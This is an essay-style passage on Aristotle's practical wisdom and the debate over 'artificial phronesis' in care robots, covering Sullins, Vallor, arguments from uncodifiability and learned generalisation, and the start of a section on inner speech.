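# Practical wisdom in robots: inner dialogue and deliberation as approaches to artificial phronesis

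## What practical wisdom is

Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, deliberate well about it and act accordingly, in pursuit of good ends. To deliberate is to work out what to do by weighing options and reasons before acting, whether or not in words. The classic account of practical wisdom, or *phronesis* in Greek, is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), chiefly in Book VI. Since about 2016, some philosophers and roboticists have asked whether a designed system could have a functional equivalent, which they call artificial phronesis. A group in Palermo has built robots that talk to themselves aloud to work through small conflicts. People who are hopeful about such machines and people who doubt them both draw on Aristotle's account.

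### A knife at lunch

In a hypothetical case, a care robot lays the tables in a nursing home, following an etiquette chart that puts a knife to the right of every plate. Mrs Keane, a resident with dementia, asks the robot for her knife. She cut her thumb with one at lunch yesterday. At supper, a helper humiliated her by refusing her a knife in front of the whole table, and she put down her fork and ate nothing more.

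Judging by the chart alone, the robot should hand over the knife, but the accident suggests it should refuse. A wise carer would first ask what is for lunch, since Mrs Keane won't need a knife for fish that is soft enough to eat with a fork. She would also ask how the cut happened. If Mrs Keane was peeling an apple with a steak knife, the steak knife may have been the problem. The carer would check whether Mrs Keane is calm and her hands are steady today, and consider why she is asking for the knife. Mrs Keane may want to cut something, or, having laid a family table for fifty years, she may see that her own place setting is wrong.

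Suppose Mrs Keane's hands are steady and the lunch is soft. The carer puts a round-ended butter knife at every place, so that nobody stands out. She doesn't mention yesterday. She sits next to Mrs Keane, and afterwards she tells the evening shift what worked. If lunch were lamb chops, she might ask the kitchen to cut up everyone's meat beforehand. On a bad day she might say no, quietly and away from the table.

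The carer did not simply choose between giving and refusing. In *Phronesis*, the philosopher Candace Vogler objects to psychological research that presents people with two options, "do A" or "don't do A", when life normally offers indefinitely many responses. She argues that practically wise people often find a new response to avoid doing something bad, and that they also anticipate trouble. In one research scenario she discusses, a best man is at a railway station without his wallet or phone, wondering whether to steal a train ticket. Vogler thinks he reasoned badly earlier, when he decided to travel on the last possible train. By the same argument, Mrs Keane's carer would have had less to repair if yesterday's supper had been handled more wisely.

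### Neither science nor craft

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from other ways of getting things right. Scientific knowledge, in his sense, concerns what cannot be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle. Nobody deliberates about such things, and a person who has scientific knowledge can demonstrate them from first principles. No demonstration will settle whether Mrs Keane gets a knife, because either outcome is possible.

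Craft deals with things that could be otherwise, but it aims at a product distinct from the making, so a table has been laid well if it looks right. Good action, Aristotle says, is itself the end. Handing Mrs Keane a knife with a sigh is therefore a different deed from handing it over gladly, although the table looks the same afterwards. He adds that in a craft, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, since a cook who deliberately oversalts the soup can still cook. In practical wisdom, the person who errs on purpose is worse, as when a carer humiliates a resident deliberately rather than by accident.

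Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom is a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". People can calculate well about particular goods such as health or strength, but the practically wise person deliberates about what makes for a good life in general. A dietitian knows what Mrs Keane can swallow, and a safety officer knows what could cut people. The carer has to ask how this lunch fits into a life that is still worth living as she loses her memory.

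Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from understanding, which is limited to judgment. A person who hears the story of the knife and comments on it soundly has understanding. Practical wisdom concerns the same matters, but it also commands action, so a person who has it puts the knife on the table or back in the drawer.

### Deliberating about means and ends

In Book III, Aristotle says that people deliberate about means and not about ends, a claim scholars have debated ever since. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it. On a narrow reading, the carer's problem would be technical, because she already wants to look after Mrs Keane and only has to find the means.

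But "look after Mrs Keane" is too vague an end for the carer to start looking for means to it. It could mean keeping her unhurt or letting her do as she likes. Daniel Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, suggests that decision-making for Aristotle has three parts: an indeterminate end from which deliberation begins, the work of making that end determinate in the case at hand, and the search for effective means to it. In the knife case, nearly all the difficulty lies in making the end determinate. Once the carer has decided that looking after Mrs Keane today means that she eats lunch unhurt and on the same footing as her neighbours, choosing the butter knife takes little further thought. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, someone who wants a just resolution of a conflict must determine what justice consists in under the circumstances,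 which is an ethical inquiry rather than a search for means.

Not everyone accepts this reading of Aristotle. Its supporters worry that if reason only finds means to what desire has already picked, then human ends are irrational, which Aristotle plainly did not believe. So they take "things towards the end", the literal sense of the Greek phrase that translators often render as "means", to include settling what counts as the end. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle’s Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, replies that this erases the distinction he was drawing, and that he meant it when he denied that we deliberate about ends. In her view, deliberation for Aristotle is one narrow kind of reasoning, about practical matters within the agent's power, and he has other words, such as searching and defining, for rational reflection on ends. Her textual case is serious, but it makes less difference to the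 carer than it might seem, since both sides allow that reason helps specify ends and disagree over whether Aristotle would call that deliberation. In the broad sense of weighing options and reasons before acting, the carer deliberates about both means and ends.

Aristotle holds that deliberating well requires a good end, since a bad man can calculate correctly and end up with a great evil. He also requires sound reasoning. A helper who brings the butter knife only because he wrongly believes that the steak knives are in the wash has done the right thing by luck. Good deliberation must also be timely, so a carer who reasons perfectly but lets the soup go cold has not deliberated well.

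### Seeing the particular case

Practical wisdom needs both general knowledge and knowledge of particulars, but if a person could have only one, Aristotle would choose knowledge of particulars. For example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows that chicken is wholesome. A person can be wrong about either the general rule or the particular case. The helper at supper may have been right that sharp knives are dangerous to Mrs Keane but wrong about the knife in front of him, which was blunt.

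Commentators set out this kind of reasoning as a practical syllogism. The major premise identifies some good to achieve, the minor premise locates that good in the present situation, and on a common reading the conclusion is the act itself. The carer's might run as follows:

> A resident should be able to eat as her neighbours do.
>
> With this round-ended knife by her plate, Mrs Keane can do so.
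>
> (The carer lays the knife.)

The chart also yields a syllogism: every place gets a knife, this is a place, so a knife goes here. A nervous supervisor would have another: nobody who has just cut herself gets a knife, Mrs Keane has just cut herself, so she gets none. All these syllogisms are valid, so their form does not settle which one to act on. That depends on which facts about the lunch a person picks out as important. Aristotle thinks we grasp such facts through a kind of perception, which he compares to seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle. Many philosophers conclude that practical wisdom is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could state it in full as rules for someone without judgement to apply.

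Learning to recognize what matters in a particular situation takes time. Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians, but that nobody expects a young person to have practical wisdom. Mathematical objects are grasped by abstraction, while practical wisdom requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only from experience. For the same reason, he advises paying as much attention to the unproved sayings of experienced people as to demonstrations. For example, an experienced hospital worker who says that something should wait until another day may be right even if she hasn't yet explained why.

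Practical wisdom also requires habituation, the shaping of feeling and conduct by repeated practice. With experience alone, someone could work in nursing homes for thirty years and learn mainly how to get through a shift. Aristotle argues in Book II that a person becomes fair by doing fair things, much as a beginner learns an instrument by playing it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, people form good habits in childhood and gain practical wisdom when their reason has matured, but nobody acquires complete virtues first and adds wisdom afterwards. A well-raised child has a low-grade form of virtue, which becomes full virtue as she relies less on others, forms a larger picture of human life, and responds better emotionally.

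### Cleverness, and why wisdom needs virtue

Another helper on the ward might notice everything the wise carer noticed but want only a quiet shift. He tells Mrs Keane warmly that her knife is in the wash and will be along in a minute, knowing that she will have forgotten by pudding, and this works every day.

Aristotle describes cleverness as the power to hit whatever mark one has set oneself. If the mark is noble, cleverness deserves praise, and if it is bad, cleverness is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. A carer with good aims who always brings the wrong knife, or makes a fuss about bringing the right one, is not practically wise. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a study of the chapter in question, places particular emphasis on this requirement, presenting the wise person as someone who must be cunning as well as a good deliberator, because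 wisdom includes carrying the action out well.

Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what end is best, and he holds that only a good person sees that premise correctly, because vice distorts a person's view of the starting points of action. On this account, the clever helper is not wise. He reasons faultlessly from "I want a quiet shift", but he never starts from Mrs Keane's good, and more reasoning of the same sort will not lead him to it.

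Virtue also depends on practical wisdom. Children, and even animals, can have what Aristotle calls natural virtue, a temperament that inclines them to, for example, courage or self-control. Without reason, it can do harm, as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. A kind-hearted trainee might give Mrs Keane the steak knife because she asked nicely, or cut up her food in front of everyone. He means well, but he does not yet have the practical wisdom that virtue in the strict sense requires. Aristotle writes that "virtue makes the goal right, practical wisdom the things leading to it." He then infers that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues.

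If virtue and practical wisdom each require the other, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either. Habituation solves this problem, since a child's rough virtue and rough judgement can improve together. Aristotle's claim that vice blinds people is more open to doubt. He asserts it more than he argues for it. If it means that bad people cannot see what is happening in front of them, it looks too strong, because a swindler who preys on the elderly would notice Mrs Keane's embarrassment as fast as any nurse.

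Rosalind Hursthouse's *Practical Wisdom* (2006) argues that much of what the wise person learns from experience is "just plain worldly knowledge". Some wicked people have this knowledge up to a threshold, and the wise have a superior version that goes beyond it. Hursthouse prefers to contrast the wise with people who mean well but lack experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026), by Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove, illustrates this contrast with the "nice adolescent", who has good intentions but makes a mess of things. The adolescent does not know what will actually help people. He also lacks situational appreciation, the capacity to recognise which features of a situation matter morally. A wise adult sees some features as more important than others, and sometimes sees only one as relevant, while the adolescent still weighs the disadvantage to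 himself against the honesty or kindness of the act. This account is more modest than Aristotle's but in one respect more useful, because it separates knowledge that a bad person, such as a swindler, could have from the sense of what is worth caring about.

### One capacity or several?

Psychologists trying to measure practical wisdom have run into the question of whether it is a single thing. Most of them start from a model with four components. Moral perception is noticing what matters ethically, such as Mrs Keane's shame. Moral emotion is adjusting one's feelings to fit the situation, perhaps by getting over one's irritation at a fourth request in ten minutes. Moral identity is a general conception of the life one is trying to lead, and moral adjudication is settling what to do when considerations such as safety and respect conflict. Vogler finds it hard to see how practical wisdom could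 perform any of these functions without the others.

McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) tested the model in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* They built a measure that takes 15 to 20 minutes and gave it to large, nationally representative samples in Britain and the United States. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items on which people's answers vary together, produced ten components instead of the four the theory predicted, and two further samples confirmed the result. Higher scores were associated with greater flourishing and predicted it two months later. The scores also predicted flourishing and other morally relevant outcomes better than a standard measure of moral values did alone, with an average gain in predictive power of 13.7 per cent.

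These results count against the four-part model as a description of how people's answers vary, but they do not settle whether practical wisdom is a single capacity. The ten components could be aspects of one ability or separate abilities that tend to occur together, and McLoughlin and colleagues' network analysis of the connections among them is consistent with both. Practical wisdom also predicted flourishing two months later, but this does not show that it causes flourishing.

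Some critics would drop the concept. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley has compared it to the ether of nineteenth-century physics, which scientists once thought indispensable and later did without. *Wisdom in the digital age* (2022) reports his doubt that a single measure could capture such a mixed concept, and his point that moral identity can have a dark side. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller uses the virtue of honesty to raise three concerns about the standard model, criticises two alternatives, and ends by taking seriously the view that there is no such trait as practical wisdom. For robots, the dispute affects whether it makes sense to ask which parts of practical wisdom a machine has. It does if practical wisdom is a bundle, because a machine might then have some parts and lack the rest. But if Vogler is right that the functions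 depend on one another, a machine could not really have moral perception without the others.

### Some terms for machines

A few technical terms recur in work on such robots. A cognitive architecture is a program that organises perception, memory, reasoning and action in a way modelled on a mind. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write answers, explanations and plans. An artificial moral agent would be a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them, though whether any exists is disputed.

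Engineers can write moral rules into a machine by hand or have it learn moral behaviour from examples. The etiquette chart is a hand-written rule, though not a moral one. A cautious programmer might add a moral rule that forbids knives for anyone who has had an accident in the past week. To build a robot that learns, the programmer would instead collect records of many lunches and what good carers did at each, and a training procedure would adjust the robot until its choices came close to theirs.

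## Artificial phronesis: the claim and the argument against it

Much of the discussion of artificial phronesis goes back to John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University. In *Artificial Phronēsis*, Sullins (2020) holds that practical wisdom plays a primary role in high-level moral reasoning, and asks whether anyone could program a functional equivalent of it into a machine. This is narrower than the phrase "artificial phronesis" suggests, because a functional equivalent only has to do the same job as the original. A mechanical pump, for example, can do the job of a heart without being a muscle.

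Sullins thinks a machine would need artificial phronesis to be a moral agent equivalent to a human being, but he is agnostic about whether any machine will ever have it. Someone could therefore agree with him that a robot must judge as well as Mrs Keane's carer to count as the carer's moral equal, and still doubt that any robot ever will.

His goal is a designed system that deals ethically with people and other machines, even in novel situations that require creative solutions. In the nursing home, that would mean a robot that comes up with the butter knife when its instructions offer only a knife or no knife. He sets aside the more ambitious projects of describing everything that phronesis meant in classical ethics and explaining how it works in the human mind or brain, and he does not claim that machines could become perfect moral agents.

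In *Artificial consciousness*, Antonio Chella (2023), who directs the robotics laboratory in Palermo, describes some of what an artificially wise agent would have to do. It would have to understand who is involved and what is at stake, improvise on patterns it already knows, stay aware of how other people may react, and revise its behaviour after looking back on how things went. On his account, it would not follow any single ethical theory.

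Sullins warns that machines may for some time only simulate ethical judgement, and that there is always a danger of building a "seemingly ethical simulacrum". Suppose a robot asks about Mrs Keane's thumb in a gentle voice because its designers gave it gentle phrases, then lays a steak knife by her plate because the chart puts one there. The staff might watch it less closely than they would a robot that only laid tables. Sullins intends artificial phronesis as a demanding standard for judging such machines, and in 2020 he expected real systems to fall far short of it for the foreseeable future.

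Sullins had made a stronger claim in 2016. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, a paper for a conference in Aarhus, he held that designers of social robots must solve the problem or fail to bring robots into people's daily lives. The later version is easier to defend, since a robot that lays tables can be useful in a nursing home without being anyone's moral equal. In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots*, Sullins (2023) presents a robot's inner dialogue as a step towards artificial phronesis.

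### The ladder

Sullins sorts machines into three levels: ethical impact agents, artificial ethical agents and artificial moral agents. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) illustrates the first two with self-driving cars. A car that unintentionally kills a pedestrian is an ethical impact agent, because its actions matter ethically even though it cannot reason morally. A car that calculates which crash would do the least harm is an artificial ethical agent. Its designers have built ethical considerations into it, through rules or machine learning, but the standards are theirs and they remain ultimately responsible. An artificial moral agent would guide its own moral deliberation and adapt its behaviour to the context much as people do.

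The robot with the etiquette chart is an ethical impact agent because it can hurt Mrs Keane, though nothing in its program concerns hurting anyone. Adding a rule against giving knives to people who have had accidents would make it an artificial ethical agent. Training it on records of what good carers did would leave it at the same level, because the designers chose which carers it should copy. To reach the highest level, it would have to notice for itself that the ban on knives humiliates Mrs Keane, and do something about it.

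The ladder resembles an older one by the philosopher James Moor, which Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses in light of European AI law. Moor distinguished ethical impact agents, implicit ethical agents, explicit ethical agents, and full moral agents. Both schemes leave a large gap below the top rung, and the argument over artificial phronesis concerns that gap.

Yang defines an artificial moral agent as one that can choose its own ethical standards, which seems to demand more than Aristotle asked of people. Yang replies that humans do not choose their final ends either, since nobody deliberates about whether to want a good life. A machine could therefore have a final end fixed by its makers and still control its own actions, provided it could revise the subordinate ends that people gave it. Yang imagines a machine for protecting the environment that is told to cut current emissions and proposes investing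 in clean-energy research instead. Likewise, a care robot told to "keep Mrs Keane away from knives" would have to treat the instruction as somebody's attempt to look after her, and one that might be mistaken. Yang does not think such control would make a machine responsible for its actions, because the machine would lack the feelings through which people perceive what matters morally.

### How strong a claim?

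Some researchers treat artificial phronesis as something engineers could build. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) starts from Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes from experience, and concludes that nobody could preprogram it but that a machine might acquire it through machine learning. Stenseke's doctoral dissertation from Lund, *How to build nice robots* (2025), proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue theory. Murray, Rushby and Sanchez are more guarded in *Controlling Smart Technology* (2022). They suspect that nobody could program in every ethical quandary, and that building in a general ethical theory would be about as hard. They think learning artificial phronesis may be a reasonable approach, but that it would be challenging to implement formally. They would also like safeguards that engineers can formally verify, and it is hard to see what anyone could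 prove about a learned sense of what matters.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes a separate "wisdom layer" that decides whether a system should pursue a goal at all, while the intelligent part of the system works out how best to achieve it. The case for a separate layer depends on the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. If so, making a system more intelligent will not make it wise, and its designers have to add wisdom separately. This is close to Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. But the thesis shows at most that intelligence does not guarantee wisdom, which does not establish that wisdom can be installed as a separate part. *Architectural Wisdom* also grants that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp and that wisdom has no benchmarks comparable to those for intelligence.

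The philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor thought the project could be useful even if it never succeeds. *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, her paper for the same 2016 Aarhus conference, lists abilities that phronesis brings together, including moral perception, fitting emotion, imagination and prudent deliberation, and finds none of them in artificial agents. The closest example she could find was AlphaGo, a program that had mastered the board game Go. It was excellent at finding means to one narrow end but had no understanding of what it was dealing with. She compares designing a phronetic robot to building an automated legal aid program with the wisdom of a Supreme Court justice as the specification.

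Vallor argues that artificial phronesis can serve as a regulative ideal, an aim that guides and corrects work that will not reach it. For example, an engineer might be pleased that the no-knives rule has ended cut thumbs, while someone with the ideal in mind would ask how much Mrs Keane has been eating. Vallor called artificial phronesis unrealisable for the foreseeable future, but part of her evidence is out of date, because language models can now discuss at length what games and knives are for. Her defence does not depend on that forecast, because the ideal would be just as useful for criticising a crude design if it turned out to be achievable.

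Selmer Bringsjord, who builds reasoning systems out of formal logic, took a third position at the same conference. In *Can Phronetic Robots be Engineered by Computational Logicians?*, he describes phronesis as practical reasoning that is holistic, affective, balanced and creative. These terms are too informal for a logician to work with, so he attempts an initial formalisation, drawing on Aristotle, Kant and an account of his own. He answers the title question with a no, but adds that he can engineer a "zombie" phronetic robot and has done so in his laboratory. The term "zombie" comes from philosophy of mind. According to another abstract on Aarhus University's conference pages, robots resemble zombies in lacking first-person phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be one.

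A zombie in this sense is different from the simulacrum that worries Sullins. The robot with the gentle voice and the steak knife fails at the job, and its failure would show when a lunch went badly. A perfect zombie would do everything the wise carer does but feel nothing. Sullins asks for a functional equivalent, so it is not obvious that he would have to reject the zombie. Bringsjord does not count it as phronetic, so some of the disagreement is about what "phronesis" means.

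In *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, Gerdes reaches a similar conclusion, but her argument is more puzzling. She thinks we may eventually see a robot with "as if" phronesis, which she understands as situational awareness. In her view, it would not count as an ethical agent because phronesis is presumably not computationally tractable. But if a computer can produce all the outward behavior of phronesis, the intractable part must be something else, such as understanding or feeling. If it can produce only some of that behavior, the robot is a simulacrum and will eventually make a mistake, such as laying the wrong knife.

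### Is consciousness the missing ingredient?

Chella hypothesises that an AI system with some form of artificial consciousness could, in principle, act as a moral agent. He presents this as debatable and says there is no definitive answer to whether ethical behaviour requires consciousness. Wallach and colleagues, quoted in Torrance (2014), link the two subjects more tightly, writing that machine ethics and machine consciousness are "joined at the hip".

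Chella names the computer scientist Joanna Bryson among those who disagree. She accepts that it may be possible to build an AI system that acts as a moral agent, but argues that doing so is neither necessary nor desirable, and has written that "robots should be slaves". Another researcher he cites regards moral agency as a human attribute, but shows that simple, transparent robot architectures can reproduce aspects of it, such as selecting actions. Both would rather have a machine that people can understand and remain responsible for than wait for a conscious robot.

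How much Chella's suggestion requires of a robot depends on what he means by "some form" of consciousness. In one theory he reviews, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu define "cognitive consciousness" by what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything, so even a zombie could be conscious in this sense. If Chella means felt experience, he is asking for more than Sullins's functional equivalent, and he would need to show what the experience adds to the robot's conduct at the table. It may add something, since a carer who has been ashamed herself will recognise Mrs Keane's shame quickly. This suggests that experience helps people, but a machine might be able to recognise shame in another way.

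### The argument from uncodifiability

The main objection to artificial phronesis has nothing to do with consciousness. It starts from the view that practical wisdom is not codifiable, and can be put in three lines:

> No set of rules that someone without judgement could apply would match the judgement of a practically wise person. A machine can only apply rules of that kind. So no machine can match the judgement of a practically wise person.

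The argument is valid. "Match" should mean judging about as reliably as a wise person does, including in situations nobody foresaw. If it meant getting every case right, the argument would be too easy to answer, because Sullins never promised a perfect machine and wise people make mistakes too.

The modern source for the claim about rules is John McDowell's work on virtue. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that a person who reliably sees what kindness requires need not be applying a universal principle, even one she cannot put into words. The assumption that consistent behaviour requires such a principle is, he thinks, a prejudice about what rationality involves. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is learning to add two writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008. Giving the pupil another rule for applying the first may not help, since he may misapply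 that as well. The rest of us continue the series correctly because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on such a shared sense, McDowell argues, there is no reason to insist that a complete set of rules must underlie kindness.

*Virtue and reason III*, a set of teaching notes on McDowell from 2019, explains what this means for hard cases. Suppose lunch is lamb chops and two good carers disagree about the knife, until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." On what the notes call the deductive paradigm, the case is not really hard, and the carers have not been clever enough to work out how their principles apply. If the case really is hard, perhaps good judgement is not a matter of applying principles correctly.

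McDowell's argument is persuasive as a description of moral life, but it proves less than critics of machine ethics sometimes think. It removes a reason for thinking that there must be a code, but doesn't prove that there is none. For the stronger conclusion he relies on an observation that goes back to Aristotle, that however carefully people write their rules, a case turns up in which following them mechanically would be wrong. But this observation concerns only rules that people have managed to write down. The arithmetic example is also hard to use against machines, because a pocket calculator goes on adding two past 1000 without sharing our sense of anything.

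The claim about machines is also weaker than it sounds. St George's House's *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023) defines an algorithm as a wholly determinate procedure for solving a problem in a finite series of steps, and calls it mechanical because its steps "require no resort to judgment in their operation". This is true of any ordinary computer program. The steps in the robot with the etiquette chart are about knives and plates, but those in a neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models, are multiplications and additions of numbers. A programmer could read them all without finding a rule about when to give a resident a knife.

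Delphi, an early example, is a language model trained to predict people's moral judgements using the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of ethical judgements about everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from the collection, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, one of the strongest language models of the time. Delphi's developers had not given it a list of principles to apply. The result is only modest evidence of practical wisdom, because "correct" means agreeing with the judgements in the collection, and the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. The situations were also described in words, such as "helping a friend", so somebody had already picked out what mattered, which is much of the carer's skill at lunch.

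A defender of the argument can reply that a trained network is still a set of rules. A clerk with no moral judgement could take the readings from a robot's camera, do the network's arithmetic by hand and, given enough time, reach the network's answer, "butter knife". If the network judges as well as a wise carer, the clerk has applied rules that match her judgement, which the first line of the argument implies is impossible.

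The reply is fair, but it changes what the first line means. McDowell and Aristotle make it plausible that nobody could write out morality as principles about knives, accidents and embarrassment. They give much less reason to believe that no calculation, however long and however meaningless to the person doing it, could reach the same answers. That broader claim might also rule out human wisdom, because Seo and Thorson, in a paper on AI and moral rules, treat human beings as computable in the same sense as conventional AI systems. If they are right, a clerk with enough time could in principle calculate everything a carer's brain does. Anyone who denies this needs an argument about brains, because the failure of accident policies doesn't show that brains can't be computed.

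Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that machines that infer their moral principles from examples cannot carry out human-like moral reasoning. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. But his proof only rules out a single method that works for every program. A carer has to make a good decision in time, which does not require a method for settling every possible moral question. A robot can also stop deliberating after two seconds and act on the best option it has found. Nor has anyone shown that humans can solve the halting problem.

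### Is wisdom a kind of generalisation?

Ruth Groff and John Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, offer a version of the argument that takes machine learning into account. They maintain that the exercise of phronesis is "neither rule-based nor generalization-based". For the sake of argument, they allow that a system trained on a large set of praiseworthy decisions could behave well even in new circumstances, as Hursthouse's nice adolescent does. Because good habits are regular, a machine might learn them in the form "in circumstances like these, the proper response is probably this". But Groff and Symons think it could not learn when to depart from the regular response or what to do instead.

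Groff and Symons's main evidence is that wise people rank conflicting values. In allocating medical resources, respect for an individual patient sometimes outweighs fairness across a population and sometimes doesn't. Groff and Symons can imagine training a system on examples of respect and examples of fairness, but they ask how it would know which to apply. If it needed a third set of examples to decide, that set might need ranking too. They also describe a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. Some sensible adults would forgive him for going, but Groff and Symons expect the machine to respond like a certain kind of teenager, who would insist that a promise is a promise.

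The regress of training sets is less damaging than it looks, because a designer does not have to train respect and fairness separately and then find a way to decide between them. The system could instead learn to respond to whole cases, from examples in which good doctors had already given each consideration its weight. Aristotle thinks experienced people do roughly this. On his account, the regress stops with their perception of the particular case, not with a further principle for ranking their principles. Groff and Symons would answer that the machine's weights would still be arbitrary, because it cannot reflect on the merits of its training. They had in mind systems like DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which learned to follow a list of rules but could not decide between them when they conflicted. Current language models will compare conflicting principles at length if asked, but it takes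 further evidence to show that the comparison determines what they do.

A deeper difficulty is that human judgement may itself be learned generalisation. Mrs Keane's carer has seen hundreds of lunches, some of which went badly, and her judgement about butter knives presumably owes a good deal to them. Sullins pointed out in 2016 that people meet any situation of consequence only once, so nothing in the past is wholly sufficient for deducing the right response. This is as true of the carer as of the robot. She too has only her past, her upbringing and what she can see in front of her. If these are enough for her, the uniqueness of each situation cannot be what rules out phronesis in the robot.

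Groff and Symons answer that the wise person has, besides experience, a rational power that experience cultivates. They accept that this commits them to a particular metaphysics, in which things act from powers of their own, and they reject the view that causes are at bottom regular sequences, where one kind of event follows another always or with some probability. Some powers, they argue, including phronesis, do not show themselves in such sequences at all. A reader who shares this metaphysics still needs to know why a machine could not have such a power, especially as Groff and Symons say that artefacts have powers too. They reply that phronesis is by definition a power that nobody can turn into a program. But this definition gives someone who wonders whether a program could judge wisely no independent reason to think it couldn't. Sullins looked for a solution in the work of John Dewey,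 who tried to ground phronesis in nature. If Dewey succeeded, phronesis would not have to belong to humans alone.

William Hasselberger and Micah Lott make the better case for doubting that a machine could learn wisdom from examples, although they do not offer it as a proof. In an earlier essay, in the journal issue *Persons Without Qualities* (2019), Hasselberger argued that algorithms cannot and should not replace human moral judgement. In *Where lies the grail?*, Hasselberger and Lott (2023) expressly take no stand on whether wise machines are possible. They ask what a wise machine would have to be able to do, and do not require it to work internally as people do.

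Hasselberger and Lott answer with the example of a man who makes excellent omelettes and keeps making them while his house burns down. He works efficiently but not intelligently, because acting intelligently would require knowing when, where and why to make an omelette, given everything else that is going on. He may understand perfectly well how fire behaves, but he fails to recognise what matters. Hasselberger and Lott argue that ordinary people have this kind of awareness all the time, and that it extends beyond their immediate surroundings. Someone who sees that this is a good afternoon for a walk with her grandmother is drawing on a sense of their friendship and how it fits with the rest of her life. On this account, practical wisdom is an unusually high degree of common sense.

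If Hasselberger and Lott are right, a care robot cannot learn what it needs from table settings alone, or even from records of good lunches. It would have to generalise about what matters in a life, and no fixed list covers the relevant facts. They also doubt that designers could first build a machine with human-level intelligence and then add the right values, since acting intelligently already involves treating some things as better than others. This is a problem for the separate wisdom layer in *Architectural Wisdom*, but less so for a system that learns facts and values together, as one trained on human writing might. Hasselberger and Lott leave open whether a care-giving robot could have a local "domestic-care wisdom" and not know what to do everywhere else.

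Such learning could go wrong, as McDowell's pupil suggests, because any set of examples is consistent with many ways of continuing. From the same month of lunches, one learner might gather that nobody should feel singled out, and another that butter knives go with fish. People mostly continue in the same way because they share needs, embarrassments and a sense of what is funny or cruel. A machine that shared none of these might agree with good carers for years and then do something bizarre. Still, we can only find out whether a particular system has learned enough of how people continue by watching what it does in unfamiliar cases.

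The argument against artificial phronesis depends on the claim that wise judgement is more than anything a learner could generalise from experience. The weaker claim, that nobody can write morality down as rules, is still a strong objection to the etiquette chart and to any robot that depends on its programmers having foreseen the case. Ruling out a robot that learns requires the stronger claim, and nobody has yet established it without either building it into the definition of phronesis or assuming that humans do not become wise by generalising from experience.

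## Inner speech, and whether wise judgement needs it

The Palermo group's robots deliberate by talking to themselves, which the group calls inner speech. In psychology the term usually means silent talk, and *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines it as the experience of language without audible articulation. With the robots it covers any self-directed talk, including talk that other people can hear. Mrs Keane's carer also uses inner speech if she thinks "fish today" on her way to the cutlery drawer, but it is less clear whether her judgement depends on it.

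### From conversation to silent speech

The most influential account of how inner speech develops comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote in the 1920s and 1930s. A child first uses speech in conversation with others, for example when her father talks her through a jigsaw: "Where does the blue piece go? Try the corner." Later she does the jigsaw alone and says such things aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech. Eventually she says them silently. On Vygotsky's account, she has turned the guidance an adult used to give her into a conversation with herself.

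John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought children's talk to themselves just gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Jean Piaget took the same talk as a sign that young children cannot yet adapt their speech to a listener. The research that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review mostly favours Vygotsky. This private speech usually begins at two or three and peaks at around five, and in some studies children use more of it when a task gets harder. Many older children and adults still talk to themselves aloud, but it may help them less. In a study of children aged 5 to 17, only the five-year-olds did better the more they talked.

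Vygotsky also thought that speech gets shorter as it becomes silent, because people already know what they are talking to themselves about and can leave out most of the sentence. One word can then have several meanings at once. To someone looking for a job, "interview" may mean worry, hope and the need to prepare. Charles Fernyhough calls this condensed inner speech, and contrasts it with expanded inner speech, which keeps the full sentences and turn-taking of conversation. He proposes that people normally use the condensed form and expand it under stress or when a problem is hard. The carer's "fish" is condensed, and its expanded form might be "It's fish today, so nobody will need a sharp knife."

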